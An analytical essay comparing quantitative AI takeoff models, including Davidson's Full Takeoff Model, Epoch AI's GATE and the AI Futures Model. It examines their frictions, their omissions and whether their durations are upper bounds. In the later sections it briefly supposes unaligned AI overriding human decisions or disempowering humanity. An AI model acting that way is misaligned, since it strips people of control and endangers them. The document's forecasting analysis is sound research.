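# Frictionless AI takeoff models: upper bounds, conditional forecasts or biased predictions

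## What AI takeoff models calculate

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that can do some of the work people do to AI that can do all of it, or much more. Several groups of researchers have built quantitative models that calculate takeoff duration from assumptions about computer chips, research and investment. Takeoff duration is the calendar time, in years, between two stated levels of AI capability or impact.

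The two levels need to be stated every time, because researchers choose different ones. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted from human-level AI to AI far above it. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, started earlier, from AI that falls short of people but could already transform large parts of the economy, and stopped at roughly human level. That work, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), introduced the Full Takeoff Model, which later modellers have drawn on heavily.

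### Capability and impact

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is the growth in what AI could do if people deployed it, and impact takeoff is the growth in what AI does to output, work or power once people use it. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* behind Davidson's summary describes how either one can be faster than the other. If AI becomes very capable within a year but regulators and cautious firms let it into the economy over several decades, capability takeoff is fast and impact takeoff is slow. If regulation instead keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a very advanced system gets past the barriers, nearly all of the impact arrives at once, after a capability takeoff that may have lasted years.

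Economists can measure impact takeoff with ordinary statistics. Davidson prefers to measure how long world economic growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 20%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff but harder to forecast, because more factors affect it. The headline results of the Full Takeoff Model concern capability.

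No standard statistic measures AI capability, so Davidson constructed one from cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement. Davidson weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020, so a task that fills many well-paid hours counts for more than a rare or badly paid one.

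Davidson distinguishes two senses in which AI "can do" a task. AI can *readily perform* a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI could take it over, and if they could finish those changes within a year by making them a priority. AI can *readily automate* the task if there is also enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone now doing it. For example, if people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI could readily automate email-writing only once the available chips could produce more than a billion equally useful emails a day.

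This definition doesn't require any organisation to make the change. A law firm that could profitably hand its contract work to AI within a year but never does counts the same as one that already has. The definition allows a year for adjustment, but the model does not add that year to its timeline.

### The Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson acknowledges that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already have changed the world beyond recognition. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to human labour, so AI at the 20% threshold could add something like $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

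Davidson models the transition as a distance covered at some speed. The unit of distance is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. This puts progress in chips and progress in algorithms on one scale. Engineers count physical computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good system with a tenth of the FLOP, each FLOP now counts as ten.

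The distance is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though anything from one to eight orders of magnitude seemed plausible to him.

Davidson says openly that the evidence for that guess is thin. Four orders of magnitude is a judgement somewhere in the middle of the plausible estimates. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. If two more jumps of that size would carry AI from 20% to 100%, the gap is about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in humans suggest a gap closer to two. The gap is smaller if partly automating a job is nearly as much trouble as automating all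 of it, because AI good enough to take on the first fifth of the work is then almost good enough to do the rest. The gap may exceed five if some tasks can be learned only through weeks or months of practice, while others take seconds.

Speed is the rate at which the effective compute in the world's largest training run grows. Three quantities multiply together to give that figure:

effective compute in the largest run = spending on computation × computation per dollar × software efficiency

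Because these factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson forecasts each from when investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which by default happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks.

- Spending on the largest run grows in two ways. World spending on AI computation doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's chips that goes into the largest run triples each year until it reaches a cap.
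- Computation per dollar comes from hardware research. In the historical data, each doubling of cumulative research spending went with about five doublings of computation per dollar. Davidson expects a doubling about every three years at first, then faster.
- Software efficiency comes from research on algorithms, where the returns look lower: about 1.25 doublings for each doubling of cumulative spending. With that spending growing 25% a year, software efficiency doubles roughly every 2.2 years.

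Together these give about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to begin with, a fivefold annual increase. Once the largest run can take no greater share of the world's chips, the pace falls to about 0.4. The average over the whole gap is about 0.5, and the first estimate of takeoff follows by division:

duration = distance / speed = 4 orders of magnitude / 0.5 a year = 8 years

This simple version leaves out any help from AI itself. Davidson compares it to a world in which companies use their AI only for demonstrations. The full model first raises the estimate from 8 years to about 12, because it treats human investment more carefully and adds bottlenecks, such as a delay between research on chips and production of the improved ones.

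As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy. This speeds up research and enlarges the economy, which can then spend more on chips, so effective compute grows faster still. The model repeats this calculation at each time step. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can move to the other half and double output there, and total output doubles as long as AI at least keeps pace on its own half. Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Davidson's general rule is that automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, under the best-guess strength of that bottleneck, by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight, and automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and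 about two.

With every input set to Davidson's best guess, the model calculates that automation shortens the time needed to cross the whole gap by a factor of about 2.5, from 12 years to about 5.

Because the model's inputs are very uncertain, Davidson and Epoch AI, the research group that programmed the model, also ran a Monte Carlo analysis. They simulated takeoff 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges between "conservative" and "aggressive" values. The table gives the simulated number of years between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform 100%.

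| Percentile of simulations | Tasks in the general economy | Tasks in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |

The median for the general economy is 2.9 years, compared with 5 years in the best-guess run, and Davidson attributes the difference to two causes. Some random draws wrongly implied that AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy in 2023. Redrawing them lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and the duration to about 4 years. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI is already speeding up its own development by the time it reaches 20% of the general economy. This shortens the duration by about another year.

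The table excludes simulations that do not reach full automation by 2100, which make up at least a tenth of the total. In most of these, human-level AI is very hard to build, which tends to go with slow takeoff in this model, so the table probably omits some of the longest durations. The 2.9-year median is also not precise to a tenth of a year. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the same transition. When Davidson reran the analysis assuming that human-level AI needs about 100,000 times less computation to train, the median fell to 1.7 years.

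These are outputs of the model. Davidson's own probabilities, adjusted by eye for what the model leaves out, are a separate set of numbers.

### Three later models

*GATE* (2025) presents Epoch AI's own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which has three modules. The first calculates how much effective compute results from investment in chips and research. The second uses effective compute to calculate the share of labour tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each task. The third, a standard economic growth model, calculates output from human workers, digital workers and capital. Part of that output goes back into AI investment.

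GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in how it sets investment. Davidson assumed how fast spending would grow before and after the "wake up". In GATE, an imaginary social planner chooses investment each year to maximize the value of present and future consumption, so investment responds to the returns from AI.

Epoch AI took the FLOP gap in GATE's automation module from Davidson but started it at a different point. The share of tasks automated stays at its present level until effective compute reaches the bottom of the gap, then rises by an equal amount with each tenfold increase until it reaches 100%. If the present share is close to zero and the gap is four orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude adds about 25 percentage points. AI then reaches 20%, where Davidson's gap starts, after only 0.8 orders of magnitude. The gap also ends at a different point, because GATE covers all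 labour tasks and does not separate cognitive from manual work.

The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and focuses on what happens inside a leading AI company. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, divides the path to artificial superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers dispensable as well. The third ends with superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional. This stage includes an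 earlier milestone, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Progress after the Automated Coder depends mostly on what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and at picking and interpreting experiments. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments, and that rate depends on both coding labour and computing power. Research effort improves software, which increases effective compute, which in turn improves the AI's taste, but new ideas also get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before, even without extra chips. That happens in 38% of simulations with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders. With the same parameters,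 the model's headline result, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, is under one year in 26% of simulations and under three years in 43%.

The August revision of the group's model, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), added the time needed to train a new model before improved algorithms become useful, which slows takeoff somewhat. In the autumn, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched that acceleration, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher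 moved to February 2027. This is the date of one milestone, not a takeoff duration, though faster research affects both.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) presents the narrowest of the four models. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI software at an increasing pace while the stock of chips stays the same. The key quantity, usually written *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last until software nears its limits, and if *r* is below 1, progress slows down. The model starts when AI has fully automated AI research and has no fixed end milestone.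 It estimates how many years of progress, at the earlier pace, would fit into one year or less.

### Why the durations are not comparable

The models cover different parts of the same takeoff. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of year 0. Automated Coders arrive in year 3, AI takes over all AI research in year 4, AI could readily automate every cognitive task in year 5, and superintelligence follows in year 7. The Full Takeoff Model's duration is five years, from year 0 to year 5. The AI Futures Model's is four, from year 3 to year 7, so the two overlap only in years 3 to 5. GATE's automation curve starts rising before year 0 and is still rising after year 5 if manual work takes longer to automate. Davidson and Houlden start measuring in year 4.

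Milestones that sound alike can also have different requirements. To count as TED-AI, a system must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. There need not be enough chips to do all those jobs at once, as long as half of the country's AI computing power could cover any tenth of them. Davidson's final milestone requires enough copies to replace everyone. The two medians in the table, 2.9 and 4.3 years, come from the same set of simulations and differ only in which tasks are timed.

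Readers have interpreted Davidson's figure of 2.9 years for the transition from 20% to 100% in three ways. As an upper bound on speed, it means the real transition cannot take less than 2.9 years. As a conditional forecast, it means that if the model's stated conditions hold, the transition is as likely to take less than 2.9 years as more. As a biased prediction, it belongs to a class of forecasts whose durations are too short on average.

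## What the models include and what they leave out

How plausible each of these readings is depends on what the modellers left out. A friction is anything that makes AI development, deployment or economic effect slower than a model's equations imply, and an accelerant is anything that makes them faster. The same delay can therefore be a friction for one model but not for another. The time it takes to refit a chip factory is a friction for Davidson's simple eight-year estimate, which ignores it, but not for the Full Takeoff Model, which includes it. "Frictionless" is a matter of degree, since the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all include some delays and limits.

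### Delays and limits already in the equations

In the Full Takeoff Model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Davidson ranks it as the third most important parameter for takeoff speed, after the computation needed to train human-level AI and the size of the effective FLOP gap. The model also includes a delay between chip research and production, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build a factory.

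Extra research money also takes time to speed up progress. Davidson expects annual spending on hardware research to grow by about 17% a year, up from about 5%, once investors recognize AI's potential. But progress in the model depends on cumulative spending, whose growth rate takes about eight years to reach even 10%. Davidson suspects this is a little too slow because annual spending might more than double in a single jump, though he also doubts the industry could use so much new money productively.

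The model also reserves a fixed share of tasks for machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if unlimited copies of an AI could do every cognitive task, but there were no additional equipment, world output would rise only about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. The computing power needed for experiments limits software research in a similar way.

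The definition of "readily" includes one friction by allowing at most one year for workplace changes, which shortens the measured takeoff. An early system that could take over 20% of cognitive tasks, but only after three years of reorganisation, does not meet the 20% threshold. The first system to meet it is a better one that is easier to fit into existing work, and that system is closer to one that can do everything. Davidson accounts for this by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap than he otherwise would.

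GATE's main brake is the cost of adding chips quickly. Let *x* be the computing capacity added per year, as a share of the capacity that already exists. With the default settings in the documentation that Epoch AI publishes for the model, the cost of that expansion, as a multiple of what it would cost without any hurry, is:

cost multiple = ((1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1) / (8*x*)

Adding a tenth of the existing capacity in a year costs about 1.3 times the unhurried price. Adding half costs 3.75 times the unhurried price, and doubling capacity costs ten times. The exponent is 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, because the supply chain for AI chips is unusually hard to expand. The 2 in front of *x* is a timescale in years. Epoch AI bases it on 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took about 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region.

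Research has diminishing returns in GATE as well. At any level of technology, doubling annual spending on hardware research speeds up hardware progress by only about 10%. Progress also slows as chips approach the physical limit on their efficiency, which Epoch AI puts five orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. This effect alone halves the rate of improvement by the halfway point, measured in orders of magnitude.

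The AI Futures Model has fewer links to the wider economy, but it isn't frictionless either. It accounts for ideas getting harder to find and, since August, for training time. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also describes how a shortage of computing power can hold back experiments and how growth in chips, investment and staff can slow down.

### The omissions

The table shows how the three models treat ten factors. "Slower" means the modellers think including the factor would slow progress or growth, and "faster" means they think it would speed them up. A dash means they don't say which in the documents discussed here. Two entries come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI.

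| Factor | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and deployment lags | Omitted: slower for capability, unclear for impact | Omitted: – | Training time included; wider deployment outside its scope |
| Moving workers to other tasks | Instant: slower | Instant by default: slower | – |
| Data and training environments | Omitted: slower or faster | Omitted: slower | Tied to progress in algorithms: slightly slower |
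| Physical labour and robots | Some tasks reserved for machines; milestones count only cognitive tasks | Robots omitted: slower | – |
| Market power and private incentives | Omitted: – | Market power omitted: unclear. Full benefits of research counted by default: slower if not | – |
| Regulation and deliberate slowdown | Omitted: slower | Omitted: slower | Excluded by assumption: slower |
| AI's effect on research and productivity outside AI | Omitted: – | Omitted: faster | Wider automation omitted: faster |
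| Sudden jumps in capability | Omitted: faster | Omitted: slower or faster | – |
| AI doing software research | Included | Omitted: faster (Greenblatt) | Included |
| AI speeding up chip research and production | Chip research included | Omitted: faster (Greenblatt) | Omitted: faster |

Omitting deployment lags affects the Full Takeoff Model's capability results much less than its economic results. AI's contribution to AI research and chip production drives capability takeoff in the model, and Davidson expects only short lags there because that work faces fewer regulations and doesn't depend on winning over distrustful customers. In the median simulation, world output is doubling every 0.7 years one year before AI could readily automate every cognitive task. Davidson says the missing lags strongly suggest that such growth rates are too high.

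Moving workers to other jobs is mainly a problem if AI takes over whole jobs. If it takes over only part of a job, the worker can carry on with the rest. GATE lets users assume either that workers switch tasks instantly, which is the default, or that they never switch. Epoch AI considers neither realistic.

The modellers disagree somewhat about data, but overall their judgements lean towards slower progress. Davidson thinks that including data could slow takeoff or speed it up, depending on how quickly developers can produce more. He notes that some other inputs have been doubling every one to three years, but the amount of high-quality data has not. Epoch AI says in *GATE* that leaving data out could make automation appear to arrive too early, especially for tasks that AI can learn only through physical experience or experiments. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project guesses that including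 data would delay the milestones a little.

Physical work is a larger gap in GATE than in the Full Takeoff Model, because GATE's end point covers all labour. When Epoch AI launched GATE, it acknowledged that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task, although many tasks would in practice need robots. GATE also does not model rules that might bar AI from particular occupations, such as judge. The AI Futures Project deliberately excludes government intervention. Since August, it has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible.

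Among the omitted factors that would speed up takeoff, the broadest is AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity rises mostly through better technology and methods. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it follows a path that AI cannot change, so AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not on medicines, materials or anything else. GATE holds productivity constant. Epoch AI says this may make GATE's economic estimates far too conservative. It left out AI's effect on productivity partly because, for many parameter values, growth would accelerate without limit, which the model's optimisation method couldn't handle.

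None of the takeoff speed in the Full Takeoff Model comes from sudden jumps in AI ability. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson calls a median takeoff of about three years "pretty fast" even without them. He thinks there is about a 6% chance of a jump around human-level ability that equals more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace.

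GATE also leaves out the software intelligence explosion. In its equations, the input to research is money, and a dollar buys the same amount of research no matter how capable AI becomes. AI can therefore speed up its own development only by making the world richer, which leaves more to spend on research. Greenblatt objects that this effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people. He spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, but the equations support this objection.

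The AI Futures Model has the opposite gap. In it, AI improves software but doesn't speed up chip research, chip production or the rest of the economy. Brendan Halstead, one of its builders, thinks that including faster chip development would make it quite unlikely that the takeoff from Automated Coder to TED-AI takes more than five years. Lifland adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs more labour and fewer experiments, which the model doesn't allow for.

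### Four kinds of omission

Knowing which way an omission biases a model's results is not enough to correct for it. A modeller can leave out a delay or a variable, set a parameter to a favourable value, or assume that people behave optimally, and each choice distorts the results differently.

Leaving out a delay makes a model's dates too early, but it doesn't necessarily make its takeoff too short. Suppose a model has AI reaching the 20% level in 2030 and the 100% level in 2035, and firms take three years to put each system to use. AI in use then reaches the two levels in 2033 and 2038, still five years apart. If the lag instead falls from four years to one because better AI is easier to adopt, the dates become 2034 and 2036, and impact takeoff lasts only two years.

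Both calculations assume capability advances as scheduled. But if firms are slow to use the 20% system to design chips and write software, the 100% system also arrives later, and capability takeoff lasts longer than five years. Davidson therefore expects the omitted lags to make capability takeoff slower than his model predicts. Their effect on impact takeoff depends on how one defines impact takeoff.

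A delay inside the feedback loop matters most when takeoff is fast. Three months spent training a new model is half of a six-month takeoff but makes little difference to a ten-year one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added training time to the model, and this mainly reduced the chance of very fast takeoffs. Halstead suspects that real AI research has other steps that must happen in sequence, and that these would also mainly lengthen the shortest takeoffs.

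A missing variable, such as training data, is harder to correct because the model has no setting for it. If good data runs out, extra computation may stop helping, and the model's results become less realistic with each further order of magnitude of computation. Leaving data out does little harm if it grows in step with computation. Davidson suggests that a fuller model could include a gap that developers cross with either more computation or better data.

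Leaving out a source of growth can also make a model's forecast too low, and the error can build up over time. If technology unrelated to AI would have raised output by 1% a year, then after 20 years actual output would be about 22% higher than in a model that left it out, even if the rest of the model was right.

Some models hold constant a quantity that should vary. GATE uses a fixed number for how easily plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others, and that number determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub argues that the relationship between human and AI work will change as AI improves. For example, an AI system that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later supervise or replace that professional. Golub thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions might change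 if the number were allowed to vary.

When a model includes a mechanism but gives it a favourable parameter value, as GATE does by letting workers move instantly, anyone can try another value and see how much the result changes. But modellers also choose unfavourable values. Davidson assumed that software efficiency for training human-level AI had been doubling every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular areas gave one to two years. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have since both improved faster than he expected, and updating the Full Takeoff Model moves its median date for human-level AI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

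Optimal behaviour is mainly an issue for GATE. Its social planner knows for certain that AI will eventually automate every task, and counts all of society's gains from research, including those a private company could never charge for. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and estimates that actual spending on computing capacity in 2024 was about $200 billion. The GATE paper warns that counting all the benefits of research may create a "substantial upward bias" in the modelled path of the economy. Users can switch on settings that make research spending less effective or make investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate, but both are off by default.

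This kind of optimism probably distorts the predicted dates of takeoff more than its duration. Once spending on AI reaches 20% of world output, its share can grow at most fivefold, which means that much of the increase in spending happens before AI has automated very much. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, the largest training run can keep taking a larger share of the world's chips during takeoff, which helps AI cross the gap quickly.

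Real companies might invest as much as an ideal planner would, or more. Golub points out that if the winner of a race takes most of the market, companies may overinvest early to secure the monopoly profits. They also don't bear all of the harm that AI might do, which could lead them to develop it faster than a planner who counted the harm to everyone else.

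## When a model without frictions gives an upper bound on speed

An upper bound on speed is a pace that takeoff cannot exceed, so it sets a minimum duration. If that minimum is 2.9 years, one plausible way for takeoff to last two years is enough to refute it. The claim that takeoff will probably take longer than 2.9 years is much weaker.

A driver who divides the distance by the speed limit and ignores traffic gets a true minimum for the journey time, as long as traffic never makes a car go faster, the map shows every shortcut and nobody breaks the limit. If the driver uses a typical speed instead of the limit, other drivers will often beat the answer. A takeoff model needs three similar premises before its output counts as a bound:

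- Every friction that the model leaves out slows the quantity it measures, or at least doesn't speed it up.
- The model leaves out no accelerant.
- Every parameter in the model has its fastest plausible value.

If only the first two held, the model would still support a weaker conclusion. Each run would give a minimum duration for takeoff if its parameters were correct. Half of the runs behind Davidson's median last less than 2.9 years, so the real chance of a takeoff that short would be at most 50%, provided he chose sensible ranges for the inputs. But a one-year takeoff would still be possible.

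### The fastest plausible parameters

The easiest premise to test is that the model's parameters are set to their fastest plausible values. A median run doesn't meet it, whatever the model leaves out, because about half of the runs are faster. In Davidson's simulations, 10% of takeoffs last less than 0.8 years and 1% last less than 0.3 years. The five-year run doesn't meet it either, because its inputs are best guesses rather than the fastest plausible values.

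The fastest of the 10,000 runs would be a better candidate, but it could still be too slow or too fast to mark the real limit. The simulations never draw an input from beyond the "aggressive" end of its range, and that end reflects Davidson's judgement, not a physical limit. In the footnotes to the version that Open Philanthropy published, he also says he probably made the inputs too strongly correlated, which exaggerates the extremes.

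Also, no single effective FLOP gap gives both the shortest takeoff and the earliest arrival of AI that can perform every cognitive task. Suppose training such AI takes 10³⁶ effective FLOP. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI reaches the 20% level at 10³², and if the gap is two, AI reaches it at 10³⁴. The narrower gap makes takeoff shorter, but developers wait longer for AI that can help them with research and chip design, so AI that can do everything arrives later.

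Extreme settings can also cause computational problems. Epoch AI warns that GATE's results are unreliable for some parameter values because the program can fail to find the best investment path. Epoch suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results change a lot. This check seems especially useful for anyone who pushes several settings to their limits at once.

### Accelerants outside the equations

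Each of the three main models leaves out at least one factor that would speed up takeoff. Such a model gives an upper bound on speed only if the frictions it leaves out are certain to outweigh the missing accelerating factors.

Davidson did not treat his own model as an upper bound on speed. He adjusted its results by hand, lengthening takeoff by about 30% in general to allow for delays. But he also added about ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because a sudden jump in ability could carry AI across even a wide gap. His personal 10th percentile for the length of takeoff is 0.3 years, compared with 0.8 in the simulations.

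The *Takeoff speeds report* describes another factor that could speed up takeoff. In the Full Takeoff Model, software improvements get steadily harder to find, and the first doubling of software efficiency after human-level AI usually takes more than 100 times as much research effort as a doubling takes today. But a big increase in computing power can make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile. Some algorithms have a large fixed overhead but process large amounts of data more efficiently, so researchers have little reason to refine them until they have enough computing power to use them. If every tenfold increase in computation opens up a new set of easy improvements, software could advance much faster around human-level AI than the model predicts. This matters more for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence than for the 2.9-year figure.

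GATE doesn't give an upper bound on speed because it has no software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that its equations allow software to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. Slow software progress in GATE therefore results from how its designers modelled research, and it doesn't limit what AI researchers could achieve.

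The same goes for economic growth after full automation. Models in which AI adds workers but doesn't speed up research in general often predict that growth eventually levels off. *GATE* proposes adding research outside AI to a future version, partly to test whether that prediction holds. Until someone does this, the level at which growth flattens out in these models is not an upper bound.

### A later start can make takeoff shorter

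The premise about frictions looks safer, since delays can only make things happen later. If everything missing from a model causes delay, this is a good argument for treating the model's date for an event as the earliest possible date.

Frictions can shorten takeoff by delaying its start, as well as lengthen it by delaying its end. A forecaster who knows that a model puts both dates too early therefore still can't tell whether the predicted time between them is too short. Calculating a minimum duration requires the earliest possible end date and the latest possible start date, and a model without frictions doesn't provide that start date.

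The start might be delayed more than the end because, according to Davidson, weaker AI may face longer deployment lags than stronger AI. Companies have organised most jobs around one person who knows the full context, so AI that can do only a fifth of such a job is harder to fit in than AI that can do all of it.

Suppose AI crosses a lower capability threshold at year 0 and a higher one at year 3. The weaker AI takes 4 years to have its effect on the economy and the stronger AI takes 1.5. The impacts then arrive at years 4 and 4.5. Both dates are later than in a model without lags, but takeoff has shrunk from three years to half a year:

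impact takeoff = capability takeoff + second lag − first lag = 3 + 1.5 − 4 = 0.5 years

This example assumes that slow adoption has no effect on AI development. If researchers and chip designers are also slow to use the weaker AI, the higher threshold might slip from year 3 to year 4. The impacts would then arrive at years 4 and 5.5. Capability takeoff would last four years, longer than the model's three, while impact takeoff would last a year and a half, shorter than in the model.

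Davidson therefore says the net effect of deployment lags depends on the exact definition of takeoff speed. The table applies four definitions to the original example.

| Start | End | Years | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI exists | Stronger AI exists | 0 to 3 | 3 years |
| Weaker AI has its impact | Stronger AI has its impact | 4 to 4.5 | 0.5 years |
| Weaker AI has its impact | Stronger AI exists | 4 to 3 | −1 year |
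| Weaker AI exists | Stronger AI has its impact | 0 to 4.5 | 4.5 years |

A model without lags gives three years in every row, because in the model AI has its impact as soon as it exists. Three years is too long for the second and third definitions, so it can't be a minimum for either.

Davidson discusses the first three definitions in the notes to the Open Philanthropy version. When both ends of the interval are levels of capability, he expects takeoff to be slower than in the model. When both are levels of impact, such as 5% and 20% economic growth, the shrinking lag might more than offset this. When the start is an impact and the end is a capability, he expects takeoff to be faster than in the model. His example is the time from AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output to AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to. He thinks this period will be many years shorter than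 the model predicts and could well be negative, meaning the dangerous system comes first.

The lag doesn't have to shrink, though. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 post that accompanied the report, Davidson estimates that capability takeoff will take about 3 years. But if developers align human-level AI, so that it doesn't act against people's interests, he expects organisations to take about 10 years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. By the formula above, the lag would then be roughly 7 years longer for the last tasks than for the first.

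The two views are compatible because a lag depends on the task as well as on the AI. Better AI is easier to adopt, but the last tasks to be automated include those that people are most reluctant to give up. Davidson expects workers and organisations to try to block AI that is about to replace them, and he expects people to be very cautious about letting AI run a government, even with strong evidence that it is safe. He holds this view only weakly. In AI research itself, he thinks impact will follow capability fairly closely.

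### How unused capability builds up

If AI improves faster than organisations adopt it, the gap between what it could do and what it does keeps growing. Once the barrier to adoption is removed, AI's impact can catch up quickly without further improvement in the technology.

The barrier could be a company's own strategy. Davidson points out in the post that a leading AI company may have to choose between selling its best systems and using them to build better ones. If AI can already speed up AI research, building better systems may look more attractive. Once the returns from this run out, perhaps after the company has developed superhuman AI, its main incentive is to sell, and the economy would receive several generations of progress at once. GATE can't represent this. Its social planner has no competitors, and *GATE* lists AI companies' decisions to withhold or accelerate deployment among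 the things the model doesn't capture.

Regulation could have a similar effect, and very capable AI might itself shorten the delay. Davidson imagines aligned superhuman AI persuading regulators, honestly and with good arguments, to let it cure diseases. AI that isn't aligned might override human decisions, in which case he expects impact takeoff to be faster than capability takeoff.

He puts the chance at about 15% that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI system could disempower humanity. Adding $3 trillion requires automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, yet he expects AI to be able to perform more than 60% of them, and probably more than 85%, before it becomes that dangerous. If AI were still adding less than $3 trillion a year at that point, most of what it could do for the economy would be unused.

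The release would still take some time, since organisations might need up to a year to adapt and would also need enough chips. Companies also have a strong reason not to hold back in the first place, because they need money. Davidson expects even a company that puts its own research first to sell some easy applications, if only to attract investment, and other companies may specialise in products for the wider economy.

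### World output, the best case for a bound

Treating a frictionless model as an upper bound works best for world output. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI starts producing as soon as it is capable enough and there are enough chips to run it. Companies can't use AI before it exists, and they usually take a while to start using it. If this lag were the only thing missing from the model, the output it predicts for any given date would be an upper bound on actual output.

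Growth rates are a little more complicated. These are Davidson's median doubling times for world output, by the number of years left until AI could readily automate every cognitive task:

| Years left | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years |

A doubling time of 0.7 years means the economy grows to about 2.7 times its size in a year. Davidson thinks the missing deployment lag probably makes these rates too high. Even a short lag matters a lot when growth is accelerating this quickly. If AI always took one year to have its effect, and nothing else changed, output one year before full automation would double roughly every 2.4 years, as it does in the model a year earlier.

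A constant lag delays the whole growth path, and a shrinking lag also compresses it. In the example where the lag falls from 4 years to 1.5, the economy goes through three years' worth of AI progress in six months, so the growth that comes from AI is six times as fast as it would be with a constant lag. The model's growth rates are therefore likely to be too high while the lag is holding AI back, but they could be too low while the economy is catching up. The model gives a firm upper bound only on the level of output, and only if we set aside the accelerants it omits, such as AI's effect on research in the rest of the economy.

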